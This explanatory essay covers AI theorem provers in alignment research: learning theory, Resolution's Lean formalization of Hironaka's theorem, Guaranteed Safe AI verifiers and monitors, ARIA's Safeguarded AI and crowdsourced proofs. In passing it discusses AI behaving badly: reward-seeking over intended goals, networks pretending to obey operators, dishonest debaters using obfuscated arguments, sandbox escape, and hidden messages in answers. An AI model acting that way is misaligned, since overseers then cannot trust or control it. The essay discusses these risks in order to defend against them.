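With a million examples, Bayesian learning therefore favors the simpler solution by a factor of *e*^553, or about 10^240. But the more complex one is favored if its loss is lower by more than about 0.00055 per example. With a billion examples, a difference of less than a millionth is enough. So a learner can settle on a simple, slightly wrong solution and later switch abruptly to a more complex and accurate one.

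This could matter for alignment because "do what the overseer wants" and "do what makes the overseer give a high score" might fit the training data almost equally well. If researchers could measure *λ* for each, they could predict which one Bayesian learning would favor, instead of treating the two as equally likely. Nobody can yet measure *λ* for anything as complicated as a goal.

Researchers can estimate *λ* for a trained network by making small random changes to its weights and measuring how much the loss rises. In a 2025 paper, Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues tracked these estimates while training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Changes in the estimate divided training into stages, most of which matched changes in what the network could do, such as learning common word pairs or learning to continue a repeated pattern. Later that year, Einar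 Urdshals and colleagues studied the Pythia language models, which have up to several billion weights, and found that the estimates closely tracked how far a network could be compressed before its performance dropped.

These tests show that *λ* measures something real about trained networks, but not that the free energy formula predicts which solution training will find. The formula describes a Bayesian learner that considers every setting of the weights at once, whereas training follows a single path from a random start and may never reach the best region. In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues found that small networks, trained many times, reached particular solutions about as often as Bayesian learning would predict. It is unclear how well this holds for a large language model, especially after the later training that shapes its behavior as an assistant. The formula is also an approximation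 for large *n*, and the estimates of *λ* depend on how the random changes are made.

Some of these gaps are well suited to AI provers. For example, a theorem about when ordinary training favors the same solutions as Bayesian learning would be precise, difficult and useful. But even an exact value of *λ* would only measure how much of the parameter space around a solution performs about as well, not what the network is trying to do, so a network that follows its operators' instructions could have the same *λ* as one that only pretends to.

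## What has proof automation done for alignment research so far?

Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in mid-2026, is making the biggest attempt to use AI provers on alignment theory. Its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the Lean proof about debate and previously held the same post at the UK's AI Security Institute. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the institute's alignment team. The other founders, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Murfet had left a tenured job in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus.

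Resolution used the name Sequent for its first two weeks, until the founders learned that a friend had just started a formal verification company with the same name. The new name refers to a classic method of generating proofs in logic and to resolution of singularities, a theorem in geometry that the organization has since formalized.

### A large bet on theory

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is giving Resolution $160 million. Resolution gets $108 million outright, and the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The grant is more than 5,000 times the maximum that the mathematician on Manifund requested for formalizing existing safety results.

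Hiring may be the harder condition to meet. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but the field has few experienced researchers who could start new teams. It plans to recruit these researchers rather than train beginners, and admits this could hurt newcomers' chances elsewhere. Buying more AI tokens won't remove the shortage, because people still have to choose what to prove. The founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

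They don't think any single line of research is highly likely to succeed, so they want to pursue several:

- **Scalable oversight:** using AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, for example through debate.
- **Learning theory:** predicting what training will produce, with singular learning theory as one approach.
- **Heuristic arguments:** working out what a model knows from its internals, and estimating how likely it is to do something very rare.
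- **Game theory:** designing incentives, modeling agents, and studying programs that read each other's code.
- **Personas:** finding out why a model's traits change together, as when training on insecure code makes it misbehave in ordinary conversation.

Some researchers hope that progress in one area can fill a gap in another. For example, theorems about debate describe what happens when the debaters play optimally, but training might never produce such debaters. Learning theory could help predict what training will produce.

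Resolution wants asymptotic guarantees, under which the chance of unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level if training is long enough and uses enough data. It doesn't plan to prove that any neural network is safe. Its proofs will rest on assumptions that real training doesn't fully satisfy, and the researchers would then try to bring training closer to those assumptions.

Much of the automation will be ordinary software work, such as writing instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check another's. Resolution expects people and agents to take turns building a large project. Its mathematical models will be simplified, so it thinks an experiment can add confidence in a result even after a formal proof. The founders aren't sure automation will work in time, even if the AI systems never deliberately mislead them, because mistakes about which research is promising can be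 very hard to catch.

### Why a theory of learning needs a theorem from geometry

Resolution of singularities smooths out a shape's singular points, such as sharp tips and crossings. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that this is always possible for shapes defined by polynomial equations, provided that the number system has characteristic zero, meaning that repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0. The real numbers have this property.

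The best settings of a network's weights can form a shape with singular points. For example, if a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the right output is always 0, the loss is proportional to *a*²*b*². The loss is zero whenever *a* or *b* is zero, so the best settings form two lines that cross at a singular point.

Finding the learning coefficient *λ* requires the volume of settings with loss below *δ*. This volume is easy to calculate if the loss is a product of powers of separate coordinates, such as *a*²*b*², but most losses are not. Hironaka's work guarantees that a suitable change of coordinates will put the loss into that form, apart from a factor that is never zero.

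The loss *x*² + *y*² is a simple example, since it is a sum and not a product. Take the part of the plane where |*y*| is at most |*x*|, and describe each point by *x* and the slope *t* = *y*/*x*. Then

*x*² + *y*² = *x*²(1 + *t*²).

The factor 1 + *t*² stays between 1 and 2, so the loss now approaches zero only through *x*². The volume follows in four steps:

1. In the new coordinates, a small patch of the plane has area |*x*| d*x* d*t*.
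2. For a fixed slope, the loss is below *δ* when |*x*| is less than √(*δ*/(1 + *t*²)). Integrating |*x*| over that range gives *δ*/(1 + *t*²).
3. Integrating this over slopes from −1 to 1 gives π*δ*/2.
4. The part of the plane where |*y*| is larger than |*x*| contributes the same amount, so the total is π*δ*.

This is the area of a disc of radius √*δ*, as it should be. The volume is proportional to *δ*¹, so *λ* is 1.

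Once the loss is in the right form, a shortcut gives *λ*. A coordinate that appears in the loss as *x*^(2*k*) and in the area as |*x*|^*h* contributes (*h* + 1)/(2*k*), and *λ* is the smallest of these numbers. Here *k* and *h* are both 1, so *λ* is again 1. For the loss *a*²*b*², each coordinate has *k* = 1 and *h* = 0, so *λ* is only 1/2, although the network has two weights.

Using the slope as a coordinate is an example of "blowing up" a point, because a whole line of slopes replaces the origin. Complicated losses need many blow-ups in a row. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that some finite sequence works, and Sumio Watanabe's free energy formula, which predicts which solutions Bayesian learning favors, relies on that guarantee. *An ML approach to resolution of singularities* (2023) explains that a bad choice of where to blow up can make the process much longer. It turns the choices into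 a game and trains AI agents to play it.

### A 112-page plan and a week of agents

In October 2026, Resolution announced that AI agents had translated Hironaka's theorem and its proof into Lean. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes Resolution's account of how it was done:

1. One researcher worked with agents on two plans. The first was a high-level version that a person could follow. The second ran to 112 pages and divided the proof into small steps that closely followed the existing literature.
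2. The researcher handed the plans to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents.
3. The orchestrator started agents to work out the mathematics in ordinary notation, write the Lean code and check that the project was staying on track.
4. After about a week, the agents had produced roughly 600,000 lines of Lean.

The agents needed little other guidance apart from some instructions that Resolution had developed in earlier formalization projects.

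A detailed plan helps because long formalizations tend to fail in the same ways as large software projects. An agent may work from an outdated version of a file, or repair one lemma and break several others. It may also gradually change a statement until the proof no longer leads to the intended theorem. These mistakes are easier to find if each step is small and its statement is fixed in advance.

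The agents read about 100 billion tokens and wrote about 300 million. About 90% of what they read was text the model had recently processed, which costs less to read again. Resolution estimates the total cost at $135,000, or less than 25 cents per line of Lean. The agents wrote about 500 tokens for every line they kept. A line of Lean is rarely more than a few dozen tokens long, so most of their output must have been reasoning, messages to one another and failed attempts.

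### What the library is good for

Mathematicians have accepted Hironaka's theorem for decades, so a formal proof adds little to anyone's confidence in singular learning theory. A theorist could also have declared the theorem as an axiom in Lean instead of proving it. That would have taken almost no work, but a small mistake in the statement could have made the axiom false and allowed agents to prove anything. A proof removes this danger. It also gives agents hundreds of thousands of lines of definitions and lemmas to build on, and their later proofs can pass Comparator's check that a proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

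Resolution says it has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory. In one example Clark quotes, this could lead to a better understanding of sampling, the method researchers use to estimate *λ* for a trained network. Resolution hopes this will help it shape how models learn, a goal it calls "patterning".

This benefits the theory, but it is still several steps away from alignment. Clark's account includes no new theorem about which goals training produces and no experiment that turned out differently because of the library, though two months is very little time for either to appear.

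According to Clark, formalizing a theorem like Hironaka's used to take so much expert time that a startup could hardly include it in a research plan, but it has now cost Resolution less than a thousandth of its grant. Clark concludes that a theorist whose proof depends on a difficult result from another field no longer has good reason to give up just because that result hasn't been formalized.

Translating a known proof is still much easier than finding a new one. The anonymous Lean code that Bhatt and Kollár posted in December covers number systems that Hironaka's theorem doesn't, such as arithmetic modulo 5, where 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. Mathematicians had no accepted general proof for those systems, so nobody could have written a 112-page plan based on the literature. Singular learning theory doesn't depend on the harder case, because a network's weights are real numbers.

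### What agent foundations researchers found

Researchers in agent foundations want new theory more than formal versions of old theorems, but in early 2026 they were getting little of it from AI. A colleague of David Lorell's reported that Lorell tried to hand something to a language model about once a day. The models worked best as an improved search engine, pointing out known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

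Someone later asked whether Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were better. Lorell's colleague answered that Claude Code had sped up their programming dramatically even before Fable. But they said it had mediocre taste, and they wouldn't leave it to run research code on its own. Another researcher was still testing both models and found them clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well. The person who asked had noticed no significant difference, but admitted they had become lazy about testing.

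These impressions come from a few people and concern models that newer ones have since surpassed. Lorell's work also produced a more encouraging result later in 2026, the AI-assisted proof that whenever a loose natural latent exists, a simple one that is nearly as good also exists.

The table compares this result with two others in which AI wrote the proofs.

| Result | Where it came from | What AI did | What followed |
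|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of singularities | Hironaka proved it in 1964 | Translated the proof into Lean | Resolution has extended parts of singular learning theory |
| Outcomes of 45 pairings between programs that read each other's code | Duclaux and colleagues proved them by hand | Proved 40 of them again | The method gives theorists a way to test new strategies |
| Simple natural latents exist whenever loose ones do | Wentworth and Lorell conjectured it | Helped find the first valid proof | Others improved the bound and extended the theorem |

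Only the result about natural latents was new, and later work made it much more useful. Suppose a loose latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. Lorell's first version, with a constant of 1771, guarantees only that some simple latent has an error of at most 17.7 bits. If the two observations share less information than that, the guarantee is no help, because a latent that never varies would also meet it. The improved constant, which is below 7, lowers the guaranteed error to below 0.07 bits.

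A researcher looking for natural latents can therefore concentrate on functions of the observations. If each observation has finitely many possible values, there are finitely many essentially different functions, whereas there are infinitely many loose latents. This could help researchers find the concepts inside a trained network, although the number of functions grows enormously with the number of values.

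The proof is consistent with what Lorell's colleague reported. The conjecture was a single, exactly stated inequality, and Wentworth and Lorell had already decided which conditions make a latent natural and why that matters. When agent foundations researchers complain that AI is useless for novel theory, they also mean much of that earlier work.

### A problem that still needs a theorem

Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 what a successful result from Resolution might look like. Its researchers would identify an obstacle to some way of supervising AI, and prove in a simplified setting that one training method fails because of that obstacle and another works. They would test both methods in small experiments, then ask AI companies to try the better one on their own models.

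Irving's main example of an obstacle is the obfuscated argument, which was found in experiments with people. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had pairs of people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problems. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but couldn't fix one. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

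The same thing could happen with any method in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. Irving thinks the problem is easy to model mathematically, and he had helped design a debate protocol with it in mind the year before, but in June he said nobody had a good solution. He also said nobody could yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any current method would keep working for a superintelligent system that relies on heuristics, meaning shortcuts it can't fully explain.

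An AI prover could help by finding rules for debate that avoid the problem, or by proving that no rules of a certain kind can avoid it. Resolution sees a similar opportunity in research on heuristic arguments, which has produced conjectures in complexity theory that specialists outside alignment might be able to settle. Such conjectures suit AI provers well because someone has already turned a worry about AI into a mathematical question.

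## Can AI make formal world models and specifications cheap enough to build safety on?

Cheap proofs could also have a more practical use than developing alignment theory, which is to check what an AI system is about to do before it does it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
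- A **safety specification** sets out which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right.

In the strictest version, the AI system sends each proposed action to the verifier, and the action is carried out only if there is a valid proof that it is safe. Nobody has to understand the AI system itself, so it can be a huge neural network that looks nothing like an idealized agent.

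Dalrymple and colleagues want AI safety to become more like civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

### A water tank

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a small town's water tank, and tries to pump when electricity is cheap. The tank holds 100 cubic meters.

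1. **World model:** each minute, the new level is the old level plus the water pumped in, minus the water people use. People use between 0 and 3 cubic meters a minute, and the pump can add up to 5.
2. **Specification:** the level must stay between 10 and 90.
3. **Verifier:** an action is allowed only if the level will stay within those limits however much water people use.

All three fit into one Lean theorem:

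```lean
import Mathlib

theorem stays_safe (level pumped used : ℝ)
    (h0 : 0 ≤ used) (h3 : used ≤ 3)
    (hlow : 13 ≤ level + pumped) (hhigh : level + pumped ≤ 90) :
    10 ≤ level + pumped - used ∧ level + pumped - used ≤ 90 := by
  constructor <;> linarith
```

The formula `level + pumped - used` and the two limits on `used` are the world model. The line before `:= by` is the specification, where `∧` means "and". The verifier has to check the conditions `hlow` and `hhigh` each minute. If the level is 88 and the AI system proposes to pump 4, the sum is 92 and the verifier blocks the action, but it would allow pumping 2.

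When the verifier blocks an action, a backup rule has to run the pump instead. A simple one is to pump 3 if the level is below 50 and nothing otherwise. This rule passes the check from any level between 10 and 90, so a tank that starts within the limits stays within them as long as the world model is right. This holds even if the AI system is trying to flood the town, provided it can act only through the pump.

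Dalrymple and colleagues give more ambitious examples, and the models and specifications soon become much harder to write:

| Task | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a program into another language | Which inputs the program can receive and what attackers can do | The new program does the same as the old one, without certain kinds of security hole |
| Drive a car | Roads, weather, other vehicles and people | A rulebook that ranks driving rules by priority |
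| Screen orders for DNA | How molecules cause disease | Reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxins |
| Diagnose patients | The human body and its surroundings | Correct diagnoses and effective treatments |
| Stabilize the climate | How the climate responds to interventions | A stable climate and healthy ecosystems |

A programmer could write much of the first specification in Lean today, but specifying "healthy ecosystems" would first require settling many scientific and political questions.

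World models also differ in how far people can trust them. One of the weakest kinds is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. A causal model that human experts have fully checked is much better, and a model derived from the laws of physics is better still. A single design can combine these kinds, with a strong model of the system's sensors and a weaker one of the people nearby.

### When the world model is wrong

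Suppose a pipe bursts and drains 8 cubic meters a minute. The pump can add only 5, so the tank runs low whatever the controller does. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because its assumption that `used` is at most 3 is false.

The same problem limits every guarantee of this kind. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of failure is at most one in a million according to the world model. There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, and failure is then 10% likely. The real risk is about

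0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001.

The real risk is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the proven limit of one in a million. A stronger proof that lowered the limit to one in a billion would barely reduce the real risk, because nearly all of it comes from cases where the model is wrong.

Small doubts about the model also add up over many steps, just as a policy's small failure rates do. If demand has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 3 each minute, a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues guarantees only a 0.999999^525,600 ≈ 59% chance of staying safe for a year (525,600 minutes). The true chance is probably much higher, because one minute of heavy demand rarely empties a tank, but the proof doesn't cover that.

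Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add a monitor that hands control to a backup system when something happens that the model doesn't allow. If the monitor and backup prevented 99% of the failures that a wrong model would otherwise cause, the risk in the example would fall from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000. But the backup must not depend on the same mistaken assumption as the model. The tank's backup rule would be useless against a burst pipe, while a valve that shuts off the damaged section might work.

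The researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks that planning for monitors amounts to admitting there is no guarantee, since monitors would be "entirely pointless" if there were one. The calculation shows why a monitor is worth having even with a valid proof, but it also supports his complaint that the word "guaranteed" is too strong.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, designed the program and led it at first. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced the original plan, in which a "gatekeeper" AI would keep other AI agents within agreed limits when they did jobs such as balancing an electricity grid.

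The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning, and applications. For the machine learning, ARIA intended to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop AI that could use these tools. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA canceled the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop would probably arrive "soon by default". Dalrymple had therefore already expected to turn down every applicant, and quickly agreed when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

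This forecast was right about proofs, as the mathematics of 2026 showed. The original plan also required world models that people can rely on, and it is less clear that frontier models have learned to build them.

ARIA then dropped a planned call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had thought that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but concluded that this hope had failed. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's second thesis, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published it in May 2026. Instead of mainly restraining powerful AI, the program now tries to make society harder to attack. Its work falls into five areas:

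- **Theory:** a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. The researchers include Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesianism.
- **Infrastructure:** a database where many AI agents can work on models and proofs at once, and which can reject entries that lack a valid proof.
- **Interaction:** tools that help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions in them.
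- **Social integration:** ways for the people a system affects to decide how much risk is acceptable.
- **Applications:** verified systems for real use, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA groups the first four as "Tooling", its Technical Area 1. Technical Area 2 covers applications, and ARIA is now spending £22 million in this area on eight projects to verify software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

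ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), set out an eight-week work cycle. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying something, a separate team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. The first projects were due to start in September, and ARIA had reported no results from them on its program page by early December.

### Software

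The clearest results of 2026 come from other groups that verify software. This used to be so expensive that few people tried it. seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years to verify, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026). It has 9,300 lines of code, so each person verified fewer than two lines per working day. Even so, a US military research program built verified flight-control software between 2012 and 2017, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

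AI has made such proofs much less work. In early 2026 the Lean FRO used general-purpose AI to write a Lean version of zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer. The group also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

Companies have begun to pay for such proofs too. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) describes a product that lets engineers write safety rules in plain language. An AI system searches for proofs that their code obeys the rules, and the proof assistant HOL4 checks the proofs. Ramana Kumar, who exposed the bug in Lean's kernel in July, co-founded Sequent, which is separate from the nonprofit Resolution. Sequent's first customer is the cryptocurrency exchange Curve. For one type of shared fund on Curve, Sequent's system has proved that no user can take more than a set amount from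 depositors, no matter what the user does or in what order.

Software suits this approach because a programming language has exact rules, so a large part of the world model already exists. Programmers can also state many useful properties briefly, but they still have to choose the right ones. The theorem about zlib would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, and it doesn't cover files that the compressor never produced, such as one an attacker would send.

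The proof must also cover the right layer of the system. In 2021 Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, accidentally introduced a bug into a compiler, which translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. Two years later, attackers used the bug to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. A proof about the source code would not have stopped them, because the compiler translated that code incorrectly. ARIA wants teams to extend their proofs down through compilers and eventually to the hardware.

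Ammann argues for doing this now because AI has become very good at finding bugs. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. Better bug-finding helps attackers about as much as defenders, and defenders then need time to install each fix. A proof that software is free of a whole class of bugs helps only defenders.

Verified software would make it harder for an AI system to escape from a sandbox or for a thief to steal its weights. However, ARIA estimates that only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on code alone. The rest comes from attacks that involve other methods, such as tricking employees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly welcomes using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. That seems right, because an AI system with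 permission to make payments can misuse that permission without exploiting any bug.

With AI, writing specifications and proofs for well-defined software components already takes little enough work to be a serious safety measure, but it does not align the AI systems that use those components.

### Engineered systems

Physical machines are harder to verify because someone has to show that the model matches the machine. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification to check that the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software was free of certain internal errors, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would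 reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's program, replies that the 2024 paper allows probabilistic specifications, such as a limit on how often harm may occur.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the best answer to the worry about imperfect models. A model can be imprecise without being wrong. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true and 50 degrees is safe, the exact temperature isn't needed. The tank's model likewise allows demand to be anything from 0 to 3.

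Wider ranges make a model more trustworthy, but less can be proved from it. If the tank's model allowed demand of up to 6, no controller could guarantee the water level, because the pump adds at most 5. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people can find ranges that are both wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. They probably can for a water tank, using pipe sizes and years of meter readings, but it is harder for a self-driving car, which has to deal with pedestrians and other drivers.

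AI could also help with controllers that are neural networks. It may be too hard to prove directly that such a controller keeps a power grid stable, so Ammann hopes to use certificates. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state of the system. If the number can never rise, and every dangerous state has a higher number than the starting state, the system can never reach a dangerous state. An AI system can search for a suitable function, and a small, trusted program can check it. But the certificate still relies on the model of the grid.

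Dickson asks how anyone would know, even with a perfect model, that a physical machine matches the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose earlier proposal Dalrymple and colleagues build on, would start with simple sensors and chips that have their own proofs. If someone tampered with one of these devices, it would erase its secret keys, and the rest of the system could detect this. This would make cheating harder, but the proof that a sensor detects tampering also relies on a physical model.

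AI can therefore reduce the work needed to make machines safe when engineers already understand those machines well. It can draft the equations, suggest specifications and find the proofs, but people still have to measure how the real machine behaves. The approach has had few tests so far. One ARIA team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains, but it is still working with companies to test its tools. ARIA canceled its larger call for physical applications, so strong evidence may take longer to arrive.

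### Biology and people

Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it in a whole human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds compares such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's essay, that he and Tegmark had proposed that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and that a DNA synthesis machine provably refuse to make anything else. He said they never proposed to work out automatically which DNA is safe. This is a sensible use of proof, because comparing a sequence with a list is an ordinary software problem. But the board would still have to judge what is safe, including whether someone could join approved fragments into something dangerous.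 The DNA example that Dalrymple and colleagues give is more ambitious, since it requires a limit on the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence.

Ammann suggests a cautious test that avoids simulating a whole body. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a model could check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of those cells would let the virus in. If none would, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that it is too hard for current science. DNA can also do harm without a virus, for example if someone inserts it into human cells with a gene-editing tool.

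Models of people are even less developed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of possible human behavior instead of predicting exactly what someone will do. This works for the water tank, where only total demand matters. For a chatbot, a model that allowed any reaction to any message would be true, but no message would pass the check. To prove anything useful, we would have to rule out some reactions, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

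Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that good enough models must then be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a guarantee has to cover everyone but an attacker needs only one plan that works. An AI system could manipulate some people successfully while understanding others badly. The system's knowledge might also exist only in its weights, where nobody could check it.

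Even with an accurate model of people, we would still have to define harm, which is difficult for the same reasons as defining manipulation. AI can draft specifications and find counterexamples with little human effort, but no one has shown that it can determine whether a definition of harm is complete.

In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but much less with models and specifications. Outside software, the 2026 results fit that expectation, although AI could still speed up the science that the models depend on.

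Ammann agrees that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She would use it to get valuable work out of AI systems that are too dangerous to talk to. Such a system might hide a message in its choice among several correct answers, so she would also require a proof that its answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which reveals at most one bit of information. This could work for a mathematical problem with a single solution, but a request for advice almost never has only one correct answer.

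## Could alignment theory be done as a large machine-checked collaboration?

Alignment theory has few experienced researchers, and Resolution expects to have trouble hiring enough of them. A proof assistant lets a small group accept help from people and AI agents it knows nothing about, because the kernel checks the proofs. Mathematicians have tried this on a large scale since 2024.

### How strangers can share a proof

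The example below splits up a small theorem, that the squares of two odd numbers add up to an even number. The expression `n % 2` is the remainder when *n* is divided by 2.

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 1) : n ^ 2 % 2 = 1 := by
  sorry

theorem add_odds (a b : Nat) (ha : a % 2 = 1) (hb : b % 2 = 1) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by
  sorry

theorem goal (a b : Nat) (ha : a % 2 = 1) (hb : b % 2 = 1) :
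    (a ^ 2 + b ^ 2) % 2 = 0 :=
  add_odds (a ^ 2) (b ^ 2) (odd_square a ha) (odd_square b hb)
```

The proof of `goal` is complete apart from the two lemmas above it. Two strangers could each replace the `sorry` in one lemma without reading `goal`. The organizer has to read the statement of `goal` carefully, but doesn't need to trust whoever proves the lemmas.

Larger projects usually start with a blueprint, a document that states every definition and lemma in ordinary language, links each one to its Lean version and shows which are finished. When Terence Tao and collaborators translated the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture into Lean, Tao posted lists of open tasks and recorded by hand who had claimed each one (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, *The Equational Theories Project*, 2025).

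### Twenty-two million small questions

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024, this time with no known proofs to translate. The project concerns operations, written ◇, that combine two things into one, as addition does. Such an operation may obey laws, such as the commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. The goal was to determine, for every pair of laws on a long list, whether all operations that obey one must also obey the other.

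Some cases are easy. If *x* ◇ *y* is always *x*, then *x* ◇ *x* is *x* too. But the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z* = *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*), and rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. Let *x* ◇ *y* be whichever of the two wins, with *x* ◇ *x* = *x* for a tie. The order makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. However, (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock.

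The list contained the 4,694 simplest laws, which use the operation at most four times. Pairing each law with the 4,693 others gives 22,028,942 possible implications. About 37% are true.

Computers settled most of the implications by brute force. They checked all 4.3 billion or so operations on two, three or four elements, and just 524 of these refuted more than 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. To prove the true ones, the project used automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed rules and are much older than language models. Only 10,657 true implications needed their own proof, because the rest follow from those. For example, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

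Language models contributed little. They wrote code for the project's web tools and completed some lines of Lean, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law. On most of the hard cases, the public models of the time produced no useful ideas beyond those people had already thought of.

More than fifty people took part in the project. They invented new kinds of counterexample, decided where to aim the software and formalized many of the results in Lean. A contributor claimed a task by posting a comment, and software prevented anyone else from claiming it at the same time. When a proof came in, the project's server compiled it and ran further checks, and a maintainer reviewed the code. Contributors who tried to formalize the informal proofs found serious errors in many of them. Maintainers still had to review the definitions.

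About two dozen false implications needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest task was to show that law 1729 doesn't imply law 817:

- **Law 1729:** *x* = (*y* ◇ *y*) ◇ ((*y* ◇ *x*) ◇ *y*)
- **Law 817:** *x* = *x* ◇ ((*x* ◇ *x*) ◇ (*x* ◇ *x*))

This took several months. Tao (2025) asked for help on March 22, in *Crowdsourcing the proof of 1729 != 817*, and split the remaining work into steps with numbered tasks. The project reached its main goal on April 14, after contributors had written just over 4,000 lines of Lean for this one case.

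The project later added the same questions for operations on finite sets only. One of these, whether law 677 implies law 255, was still open in March 2026, according to *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026).

Settling questions quickly can also keep people from developing new theory. Participants developed a sophisticated theory of law 854, and then someone found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. Bolan and colleagues think nobody would have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first. This matters for alignment theorists, who often need to understand why something is true more than they need the answer.

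### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The Equational Theories Project consisted of millions of questions that people could mostly tackle separately. Fermat's Last Theorem is a single statement whose proof draws on thousands of pages of earlier mathematics.

Kevin Buzzard's community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem began in 2024, with £1 million in funding over five years. Its contributors use a version of the task system from the Equational Theories Project. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. The blueprint for this initial phase is 86 pages long.

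Between August 7 and August 17, 2026, dozens of Claude agents proved the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, by an older route than Buzzard's. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. People encouraged the agents and occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking them to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

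Earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, but Anthropic reports that they then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab (2026). Members of DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, helped build Prove2Me, the platform that Anthropic switched to.

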